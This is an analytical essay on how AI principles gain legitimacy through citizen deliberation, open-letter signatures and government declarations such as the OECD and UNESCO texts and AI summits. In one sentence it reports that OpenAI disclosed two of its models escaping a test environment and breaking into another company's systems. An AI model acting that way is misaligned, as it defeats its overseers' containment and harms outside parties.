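The latest forum with published results took place in November 2025 and concerned AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. The 503 participants made up nationally representative samples from the United States and India. They met in small groups on an online platform and questioned experts. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance.

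Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants preferred this to agents guessing from a person's location or language, and that they consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

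These findings are specific enough for a company to act on, but neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's account names a product or policy that any of the six companies changed. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". She may well be right, but a company learns little if it hears only support for what it was already doing. Stanford has announced another forum for 2026 with more companies.

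In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab polled people on more concrete proposals, the contents of a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions about consumers. Its report, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups. A legislator can look up what participants thought of a particular provision. But the Colorado sample is so small that sampling error alone could move a result near 50 per cent by about 14 percentage points either way.

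### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long document about how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries.

OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 requests that a user might make, with four possible responses to each, and asked them to rank the responses and explain why. The participants did not read the Model Spec, but a language model then applied it to rank the same responses. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

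Asking people about concrete responses has a big advantage over asking about principles, because two people who both approve of "objectivity" may prefer different answers to the same question. But the 80 per cent figure depends on the model that did the ranking. OpenAI points out that this model had earlier training on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the document. OpenAI also chose the requests, and all participants had to be able to read English.

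Researchers and a language model then turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. One accepted amendment concerns political persuasion. The Model Spec already allowed persuasive political content for a general audience. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) added that this applies "regardless of the political topic", including content about a specific politician, party or campaign. An example in the same version allows the model to criticise "conversion therapy" as lacking scientific validity. This example could also have come from the survey, given where the disagreements were.

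Many participants wanted OpenAI's model to write political messages tailored to particular people, but the company refused because of the risk of large-scale manipulation. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed to do more research and product work first. The company did not check its final proposals with the participants, so it can't be sure they would recognise them.

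In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the participants' own criteria for good responses, about 15,000 in all, including those that conflict. They also made a condensed set with up to four compatible criteria for each request, which they warn often reflects the group's dominant views. They tested both sets on new responses. When the criteria favoured one response over another, an individual participant agreed a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 per cent of comparisons. A list can therefore summarise a crowd's preferences fairly well and still be a poor guide to what any one member wants.

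### Statements drafted by language models

Researchers have also used language models to write the statements that people vote on. An early system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), produced statements that were less divisive than the original positions 65.6 per cent of the time.

Google DeepMind's later system is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts 16 possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats these predictions as votes and keeps the winner. It produces four statements this way, as *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) explains, and the members themselves rank the four. They criticise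 the winner in writing, the system drafts revised versions, and the members vote again. The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), which drew on 5,734 participants, found that people rated an AI system's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. They preferred the system's statement in 56 per cent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That is a fairly small advantage over an even split, although the system took seconds and the human mediators took minutes. Groups were also less divided after using the system, unlike groups that only shared their opinions.

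*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave minorities more than their share. Being able to criticise a draft evidently gave more influence to the people who disliked it.

These experiments measured how much people liked a statement and whether their opinions moved closer together, but did not establish whether people who endorsed the same statement would apply it in the same way. This matters because the system searches for wording predicted to get everyone's approval, and vague wording gets approval easily, as the 90 per cent rule at Asilomar showed. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several critics of the approach and concludes that endorsement is not enough, because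 participants should also be able to trace and contest how a system has represented them.

Current evidence is against simulating the participants, although it would be cheaper still. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle with language models that started from the same answers. The model groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by about 34 or 44 percentage points depending on the type of model. About a fifth of the humans never posted anything, while the models almost always did. The human consensus rate ranged from 24 to 57 per cent, depending on how Shao scored participation and final answers. A logic puzzle has a correct answer, so the gap might be different for principles. But an organiser who used simulated citizens could easily announce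 an agreement that real ones would not have reached.

### Who chooses the question and who uses the answer

Critics of company-sponsored consultation argue that the sponsor decides what to ask and can ignore the reply. The Living Library's *Big tech driven deliberative projects* summarises a paper by Malkin and Alnemr that examines who commissioned such projects, what participants were allowed to consider and what resulted. In the AI cases, the sponsors clearly did decide what to ask. OpenAI chose the requests that people saw, and its survey could not have produced a recommendation to build fewer models. Anthropic let people write their own statements, but only about how a chatbot should behave.

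After public consultation, the Montréal text gained new principles, OpenAI changed its wording on political content, and Anthropic adopted a principle on disability. Most of these changes demanded little of the sponsors. The requests that OpenAI declined carried more risk for the company, but it also had good reasons to hesitate. Its participants judged single responses and had no occasion to consider what would happen if millions of people received tailored political messages. OpenAI published its refusals and the reasons for them, which the Asilomar organisers did not do for the principles that failed.

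Public support seems to have had little influence on OpenAI's later decisions about erotica. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the feature in October 2025, two months after the company had postponed it. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) connects the announcement to reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. By March 2026 the company had run into technical problems and was backing away from the feature to concentrate on business customers, though nothing suggests that public opinion had changed in those months.

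The Danish conferences had better protection against both problems, because the citizens wrote the questions and gave their report when parliament had a decision to make. After a 1987 conference on gene technology, parliament decided not to fund work on animals in a research programme, although some members may have wanted this already. But a public sponsor can lose interest too, and the Danish government dissolved the Board of Technology in 2011. According to Participedia, a private foundation now carries on its work.

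## Collecting signatures from individuals and organisations

Organisers who already have a text can skip the ratings and workshops and ask people to sign it. This is quick and can produce tens of thousands of names. How much an outsider can learn from the names depends on who else would have signed.

### When a signature is informative

A signature is a signal, an act from which others infer something they can't observe directly, such as what the signer believes or intends. It is informative only if people who hold that belief or intention sign more often than people who don't.

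Suppose that 30 per cent of AI firms are committed to a list of principles, meaning they would follow it even at considerable expense. Signing is free and brings some good publicity, so 95 per cent of the committed firms sign, but so do 80 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 firms, 845 sign, of which 285 are committed. Learning that a firm has signed should therefore raise our estimate of the probability that it is committed from 30 per cent to about 34 per cent.

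If the list instead required something that uncommitted firms would rather avoid, such as admitting outside inspectors, perhaps only 20 per cent of them would sign. There would then be 285 committed signers and 140 uncommitted ones, and the estimate would rise to about 67 per cent.

Bayes' rule gives the same answers in one step. We multiply the odds that a firm is committed (30 to 70) by the ratio of the two signing rates, which is about 1.2 for the easy list and 4.75 for the demanding one. The same method works for firms that don't sign:

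| Uncommitted firms that would sign | Estimate for a firm that signs | Estimate for a firm that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 34% | 10% |
| 20% | 67% | 3% |

When a list of principles is easy to endorse, a missing signature changes the estimate of a firm's commitment far more than a signature does. This assumes that every firm was asked to sign and that committed firms rarely refuse. The second assumption may be false if some committed firms think the list is too weak.

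A firm that signs five easy lists isn't much more convincing than one that signs a single list, because a firm that signs one for the publicity will probably sign the next four for the same reason. If the five decisions were independent, the estimate would reach about 50 per cent.

### Cheap talk and costly pledges

Game theorists use "cheap talk" for statements that take no money or effort to make and carry no penalty if false. Cheap talk can be fully informative when both sides want the same thing, as when two drivers on a narrow road signal who will go first. It is less informative when a firm wants a regulator's trust whether or not the firm deserves it.

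CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or financial harm. Several of the kinds it describes could apply to AI pledges.

A firm constrains itself when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model before release. This works only if the promise is specific enough for outsiders to notice a breach, and a promise to be "beneficial" is generally too vague for that.

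Sunk costs are those a firm pays at the start, such as the cost of building a testing facility. They are evidence of commitment only if the expense is more worthwhile for a committed firm than for an uncommitted one. A £1 million signing fee would be very weak evidence for a company worth billions, which could easily pay it for the publicity whether or not it was committed. A testing facility is better evidence, because a firm that didn't intend to test anything would have less use for it.

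A firm might also commit to later costs, such as paying for an outside audit every year or a fine if it breaks its word. Suppose signing brings publicity worth £5 million, following the principles costs £15 million, and the fine for ignoring them is £20 million. If inspectors catch one violator in ten, the expected fine is £2 million, and an uncommitted firm gains by signing and ignoring the list. If they catch half, the expected fine is £10 million, and the firm does better not to sign. The size of a penalty therefore means little without some idea of how likely the firm is to pay it.

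Individuals can also signal their beliefs by giving something up. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI to build systems that may be impossible to control, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Few people would give up such a job over a danger they didn't believe in, so his resignation is much stronger evidence of his beliefs than a signature would be. But we can't infer much about the colleagues who stayed, since some may be equally worried but need the salary or think they can do more good from inside.

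### Why the number of signatures has no denominator

Organisers can count the people who sign, but they rarely know how many read the text and disagreed. If 1,171 people sign, that is 23 per cent of a group of 5,000 but 6 per cent of a group of 20,000. With an open web form, nobody can say what the group is, so nobody can calculate the percentage who signed.

Signature totals also grow with publicity. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. People Matters, citing NBC News, reported over 800 signatures by the evening of 21 October. The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 the next day, and the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, later reported over 50,000. Support for a ban presumably did not grow at the same rate.

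A signature count without a denominator can also understate support. The institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training had over 50,000 signatures within two months, a tiny share of the world's adults. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which about 60 per cent of respondents supported the pause.

Surveys of AI researchers do have denominators, though not always good ones. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 randomly selected authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 for one of the largest, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260, or 4.3 per cent of those invited. When asked what one thing about AI worried them most, 10.6 per cent of researchers named malicious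 use, the most common answer, and only 3 per cent named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival.

A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts asked a different question, and half of the respondents gave a probability of 5 per cent or more to AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The two surveys' results are compatible, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, worry most about misinformation, which is already here, and still sincerely sign a statement that extinction deserves attention. The 3 per cent figure shows that most researchers had a different main worry in 2024, but it doesn't show that 97 per cent would refuse to sign.

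Researchers' views on speed are closer to what the open letters are about. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent were in favour. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). The questions differ too much to measure a trend, since a person can reject "as quickly as possible" and be content with the current pace, and "slowing or stopping" combines two different policies. Researchers may well have become more worried, though, given how fast AI advanced between the two surveys.

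Who the researchers work for probably matters too. In the 2024 survey, 77 per cent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics and staff at frontier companies differed over whether AI progress could become explosive. A letter signed only by company staff could easily reflect a view that is common among them but held by a minority of the field, or the reverse.

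### What signers of the pause letter wanted

We have some direct evidence of what people meant by signing the pause letter. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly all the early signers from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the signers, including professors of computer science and law, working researchers and company heads.

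Almost none had signed with much hope of getting a six-month pause, and several thought a pause was unrealistic or the wrong step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

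They signed mainly to get attention. Some wanted regulators to act. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Others hoped to alert the public, or to give developers an excuse to be careful in a race that no developer could safely leave on its own. All of them thought AI companies were moving too fast, but they wanted very different things done about it. James Koppel, who works on software quality, thought nobody should develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a research company, didn't want OpenAI to stop what it was doing.

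The sample is small, and the people who answered may have been the ones most eager to explain themselves. Most of the interviews took place in April and May 2023, after weeks of public criticism of the letter, so some signers may have played down their original support. Struckman and Kupiec mostly describe the proportions in words, so we can't say exactly how many signers shared the letter's stated aims. Even so, the interviews are good evidence that a signature on this letter was a poor guide to whether someone wanted the pause, and a much better guide to whether they wanted more caution.

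### How length and specificity affect who signs

The pause letter had several paragraphs of argument, and readers could not tell which of them a signer accepted. Later organisers wrote shorter texts.

| Statement | Length | What it asks for | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Several paragraphs | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 50,000 within two months |
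| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 words | Making the risk of extinction a global priority | Hundreds of leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 30 words | A ban until two conditions are met | Over 50,000, many of them from outside AI |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | About 160 words | US support for developing ways to slow AI | 1,171 employees of AI companies |

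The Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement, whose signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the sentence and argues that we should take the warning seriously because so many leading experts signed it, many of them independent of industry. The statement is short, so it is fairly clear what the signers endorsed. But they didn't have to say how likely extinction was or what anyone should do about it, and the heads of three AI companies could sign without stopping any projects.

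The superintelligence statement is almost as short but far more demanding. Its signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and most of the public firmly supports it. A signer writing in Asia Times stressed that this was a call for a ban rather than a temporary pause. The signers include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

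A demanding text can evidently attract a broad coalition. One reason may be that most of the famous signers don't build AI, so they would give up little under a ban. Another may be that the conditions for lifting the ban are vague. Someone who would lift it once 60 per cent of scientists were satisfied could sign alongside someone who expects never to be satisfied.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier AI companies warn that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatures on the first day (*AI researchers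 call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026).

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, calls the statement's wording careful and slightly vague, and notes that it doesn't call for any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told her that many signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". But one signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote beside his name that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Signers with either view can support developing a way to slow down because the statement doesn't specify when anyone should use it.

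The request also commits the companies to little, because it asks a government to act first. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* raises doubts about the calls for a slowdown and reports that China has called them a "Cold War tactic". A slowdown that applied to everyone might well suit the companies already in the lead. The signers may still be sincere, but a firm could support this text either because its own research frightened it or because it wanted to protect its lead. Junior staff at Anthropic presumably also took little risk in signing a letter that their chief executive had signed.

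These comparisons can't isolate the effect of wording, because the organisers approached different people at different times. *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, which had alarmed many people in the industry. An organiser could learn more by sending two versions of a statement to randomly chosen halves of the same mailing list.

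### When an organisation signs

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, has endorsements from organisations as different as the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. This range is impressive, but supporters are even harder to count when organisations sign than when individuals do. If the board of a union with 100,000 members votes 12 to 8 to sign a declaration, a campaigner might count all 100,000 as supporters, although we know only that 12 people voted for it.

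An organisation can commit staff and money in a way that most individuals can't, and its members can complain if it ignores what it signed. It would help if organisations said who decided to sign and whether they consulted their members.

### The case for collecting signatures

Signatures can be useful even when they are poor evidence of commitment. Suppose ten researchers at a company are all worried about its plans, but each believes the other nine are not, so nobody speaks up for fear of looking foolish. If all ten names appear on a letter, they learn that the others share their worry, and the next person to raise it in a meeting takes much less of a risk, even if nobody's opinion of the plans has changed.

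A public letter can also create common knowledge, which means everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Common knowledge matters because a company that would slow down only if its rivals did needs to know that they are willing, and that they know it is willing too. Signatures could make it easier for companies to start discussing a slowdown, though signing isn't a promise to slow down.

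Signing first can still be uncomfortable. Organisers can help by collecting names privately and publishing them together, as the Future of Life Institute did with the pause letter. Struckman and Kupiec report that the letter had signatures from hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. Those names then made its view look respectable to people who had never thought about it, even though many of the signers disagreed with much of the text. This helps campaigners, but it makes it harder for readers to tell from the signatures what experts think.

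Signatures also leave a public record. If the US government proposes tools for slowing AI, journalists can ask the executives who signed *Pacing the Frontier* whether they support the proposal. The record would be more useful if the signers had named a particular tool.

### Refusals and published reservations

We can usually learn little from a missing name on an open letter, because the person may never have seen it. A refusal with reasons is much more useful. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them were asked from an existential-risk perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the 2,778 people who took part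 were more worried than the field as a whole. We can't tell from his refusal how many did, but it points to a specific bias to look for.

The reasons people give for refusing to sign also show which way they disagree. Someone may reject a text because it goes too far or, like Bill Hibbard with the Asilomar list, because it leaves out something important, so counting both as opponents would be misleading.

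Reservations serve a similar purpose for people who sign, as Dan Weld's did at Asilomar. *Pacing the Frontier* published 76 personal comments, some of which go well beyond the shared text. Schulman, for instance, wants companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. A legislator who reads this could ask the other signers whether they agree. Most readers of the pause letter saw only Vardi's name, though his view of the letter would have been at least as useful to them.

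Organisers could get much of this information by keeping a list of the people they invite and offering each a choice of replies, such as "I agree with all of it", "I support it with reservations", "it goes too far" and "it doesn't go far enough". People who decline may not want their names made public, especially if their employer has signed, but organisers could still publish the totals and, with permission, the reasons.

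## Declarations endorsed by governments

There are only about 200 governments, so anyone can look up which ones did not endorse a declaration, whereas organisers who collect signatures from individuals rarely know how many people could have signed. Working out what the endorsing governments agreed to is harder than counting them, because a government can support a list of AI principles in at least three ways, one of which requires little more than not objecting.

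### Adhering, joining a consensus and endorsing at a summit

The OECD's text on AI is a Recommendation, which commits governments politically but not legally. The OECD's governing council can also adopt Decisions, which are legally binding on every member that doesn't abstain. The Recommendation applies to OECD members because their representatives adopted it, while a non-member such as Brazil has to decide separately to adhere.

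A UNESCO recommendation goes to a conference of all the member states, and if none objects, every member counts as having adopted it. No government has to sign, and one that disliked much of the text counts the same as one that wrote it. Members can apply the AI recommendation on a "voluntary" basis, according to IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), though UNESCO's constitution requires them to report what they have done about its recommendations.

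A government endorses a summit declaration by letting the host add its name to the text, and it usually doesn't have to report to anyone afterwards. A missing name is more informative on a declaration than on an open letter, because a government that attends the summit but isn't listed has probably decided not to endorse the text.

### Drafting the OECD and UNESCO texts

In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to set up a group of more than 50 experts from governments, industry, trade unions, universities and campaign groups. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's work into draft principles and approved them in March 2019, and ministers adopted them in May. Forty-two countries initially adopted the principles, according to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019).

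The council has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system. In May 2024 it added, among other things, passages on misinformation and on making sure that people can safely override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

In its five-year review, the OECD (2024) counted 46 adherents: its 38 members and eight other countries. In a May 2024 announcement, it counted 47, including the European Union (OECD, 2024). Saudi Arabia had joined by June 2025, one of ten non-members to do so, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). The current total is probably 48, assuming the ten include the EU. The OECD's overview page gives 47, most likely because it is out of date.

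The OECD's committee, rather than the adherents, is formally required to report to the council within five years of the latest revision (by May 2029) and at least every ten years after that. The OECD also invites national officials to complete a survey of their AI policies twice a year, but the Recommendation doesn't oblige them to answer.

Governments negotiated UNESCO's text for much longer, and UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) describes the process in unusual detail. Twenty-four independent experts, chosen for regional balance, wrote a first version in six weeks in spring 2020 and revised it after a public consultation that summer. Forty-eight member states then sent comments. When delegates met online in April 2021, they got through only a small part of the draft, so the chair organised three weeks of extra sessions. Delegates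 spent a little over 40 hours in those sessions on more than 300 amendments, an average of roughly eight minutes each.

The chair's rules affected the final text. Delegates had agreed to discuss only highly important, substantive amendments, and the chair refused late ones, including an addition proposed by Iran. Many delegates also withdrew amendments that nobody else supported.

The rapporteur recorded objections by country. Russia said that not every country recognises the concept of gender diversity. Russia and Iran objected that a reference to protecting whistle-blowers would be meaningless under their laws. Singapore wanted the passage on sharing code to make clear who would receive it, and Japan thought it was too early to rule out legal personality for AI systems. This record is close to what Beatty and Moore ask of expert groups, and much more than the EU's experts published. However,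 the objections are in a procedural report that few readers of the recommendation will read.

The report also shows how loosely diplomats can use the word "consensus". Several times, delegates rejected a proposal "by consensus", and the country that had made it then asked the rapporteur to note its concern. Evidently that country still disagreed but had stopped blocking the decision.

Governments can accept quite demanding language if they don't have to follow it, which helps to explain why so many could accept UNESCO's recommendation. Russia proposed stating that members would apply it "on a voluntary basis". Several delegates thought this was obvious, but they agreed. When they came to the role of businesses, they cited those words as a reason not to weaken the text much further. IPS points out that the recommendation opposes using AI for mass surveillance, although UNESCO's members include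 countries known to do so.

All 193 UNESCO member states adopted the recommendation on 23 November 2021, according to AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*. But only 102 of them took part in the formal negotiations.

The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time and attended only as an observer. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again. According to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025), the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026 and the country remains a full member until then. Michigan Public (2025) quotes a State Department spokesperson who accused UNESCO of advancing "divisive social and cultural causes". She criticized the agency as a whole, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of what the US government thinks about the AI recommendation.

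### Four AI summits

The AI summits have produced shorter texts. An outsider can check a promise fairly easily if it specifies who will act, what they will do and by when, so the last column of the table lists the clauses that come closest to specifying all three.

| Summit | Endorsers | Notable refusals | Clauses with an actor, an act and a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None | The countries would meet again in 2024 |
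| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU for the leaders' declaration; 27 and the EU for the ministers' statement | China attended the ministers' session but did not sign | Governments aimed to discuss proposals on severe risks before the next summit, in France |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China | The US and the UK | Endorsers would follow up at named meetings in 2025 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries and 2 international organisations, including the US, the UK and China | No major power | None |

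Most of the promises with dates are to hold another meeting. The New Delhi declaration has the most endorsers but doesn't promise one. In the text reproduced by Vikaspedia, an Indian government portal, the endorsers "take note" of something six times, which in diplomacy means acknowledging it without necessarily approving of it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The closest the declaration comes to a commitment on safety is a statement, accepted by both Russia and Ukraine while they were at war with each other, that the endorsers "recognize the importance of security in AI systems".

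Governments had also settled the wording before delegates arrived in New Delhi. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft that officials sent to EU delegations on 10 February, nine days before the date in its preamble. The body is almost identical to the final version, with a blank for the number of countries. The endorsements therefore show what officials in each capital were willing to accept, and the discussions at the summit probably had little effect on them.

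Reported numbers of endorsers differ depending on the date and on whether countries and international organisations are counted together. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) lists 86 countries and two international organisations. These add up to the 88 officially announced on 21 February, as reported in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, and the Indian ministry raised its total to 91, according to Sambad English's *91 countries, global bodies endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

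Eighty-nine countries and two organisations endorsed the declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* names the organisations as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) leaves out the fund and lists 89 countries and the EU. The figure of "91 countries" wrongly counts the two organisations as countries.

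About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. The headline's figure of 81 doesn't match the official count of 88 quoted in the article. If all 88 endorsers attended, about 30 countries attended without endorsing the declaration. Some may have objected to it, and others may not have got round to endorsing it.

### Three summits on military AI

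The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The table draws mainly on *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

| Summit | Document | Countries endorsing | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
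| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | No |

Waldersee (2026) writes in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that China joined neither of the earlier agreements, but her Reuters report covers both summits in one sentence. The RSIS account describes them separately and is more likely to be right.

The drop in 2026 is partly due to timing. Waldersee counted 35 endorsers out of 85 countries present on the final day. RSIS put the number at 40 three weeks later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* lists 45. If the figures for the earlier summits include countries that joined late, the gap on the day was smaller than it looks, but even 45 is well below the 2024 figure.

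REAIM (2026) is fairly practical. It invites governments to review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails, train personnel before they use a system in operations, and appoint someone such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". But it sets no deadlines, and several of the more demanding items begin with "consider" or "encourage". RSIS points out that it also omits three of the five core recommendations of an expert commission attached to the summits. One of the three was a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

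### Why governments decline to endorse

One explanation for the drop is that governments are less willing to endorse more specific texts. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. New Delhi is consistent with this explanation, since its text had the least content and attracted the most endorsers.

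Politics is the other obvious explanation. Several delegates at A Coruña said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The United States endorsed the first two military texts under President Biden and declined the third under President Trump. Trump's government had also refused to sign in Paris, shortly after he took office.

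We can partly separate the two by comparing how a single government treated different texts. In February 2026 the Trump administration declined to endorse the military document, then endorsed the New Delhi declaration about two weeks later. China endorsed the military text of 2023 but not that of 2024, and Xi Jinping was in power throughout. A change of government can't explain either difference, so something about the text or its subject presumably mattered in both cases.

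Neither explanation fits Britain as well. The government said it refused to sign the Paris statement partly because it lacked practical clarity about global governance. A year later, the same government endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is at least as vague. It also endorsed the military document that the United States declined to endorse.

UNESCO's recommendation suggests that detail alone doesn't deter governments. It has more than 130 paragraphs covering eleven policy areas, yet far more governments have endorsed it than have endorsed any of the summit texts. Governments seem to dislike detail that would restrict something they want to do. In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states had the most to lose from new limits, and according to RSIS all of them voted against the resolution or abstained.

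Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said at A Coruña that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits on military AI but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. Support for the same text could therefore fall if relations between countries worsened, because each government would trust the others less to keep to it. Specific wording and political change may both have reduced support in 2026, and the effect of one probably depends on the other.

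There have been only seven summits, on different subjects, which is too little evidence to assign a percentage to either cause. The change of president is probably the main reason the United States dropped out of the military series. For the smaller countries that left, Afina's explanation and the transatlantic one are both plausible. Organisers could learn more by asking each government which paragraphs it could not accept, as UNESCO's rapporteur effectively did.

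### A reported agreement between Trump and Xi

In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told the broadcaster CNBC after returning from the meeting that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

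We can't tell from Bessent's account alone what "involved" means. It could describe an officer who has a minute to approve a hundred targets chosen by software, or one who spends an hour on each. The military document that both countries had declined in February is more specific. It says that AI should support human judgement without replacing it, and that the right degree of human involvement depends on factors such as training, fatigue and the risks.

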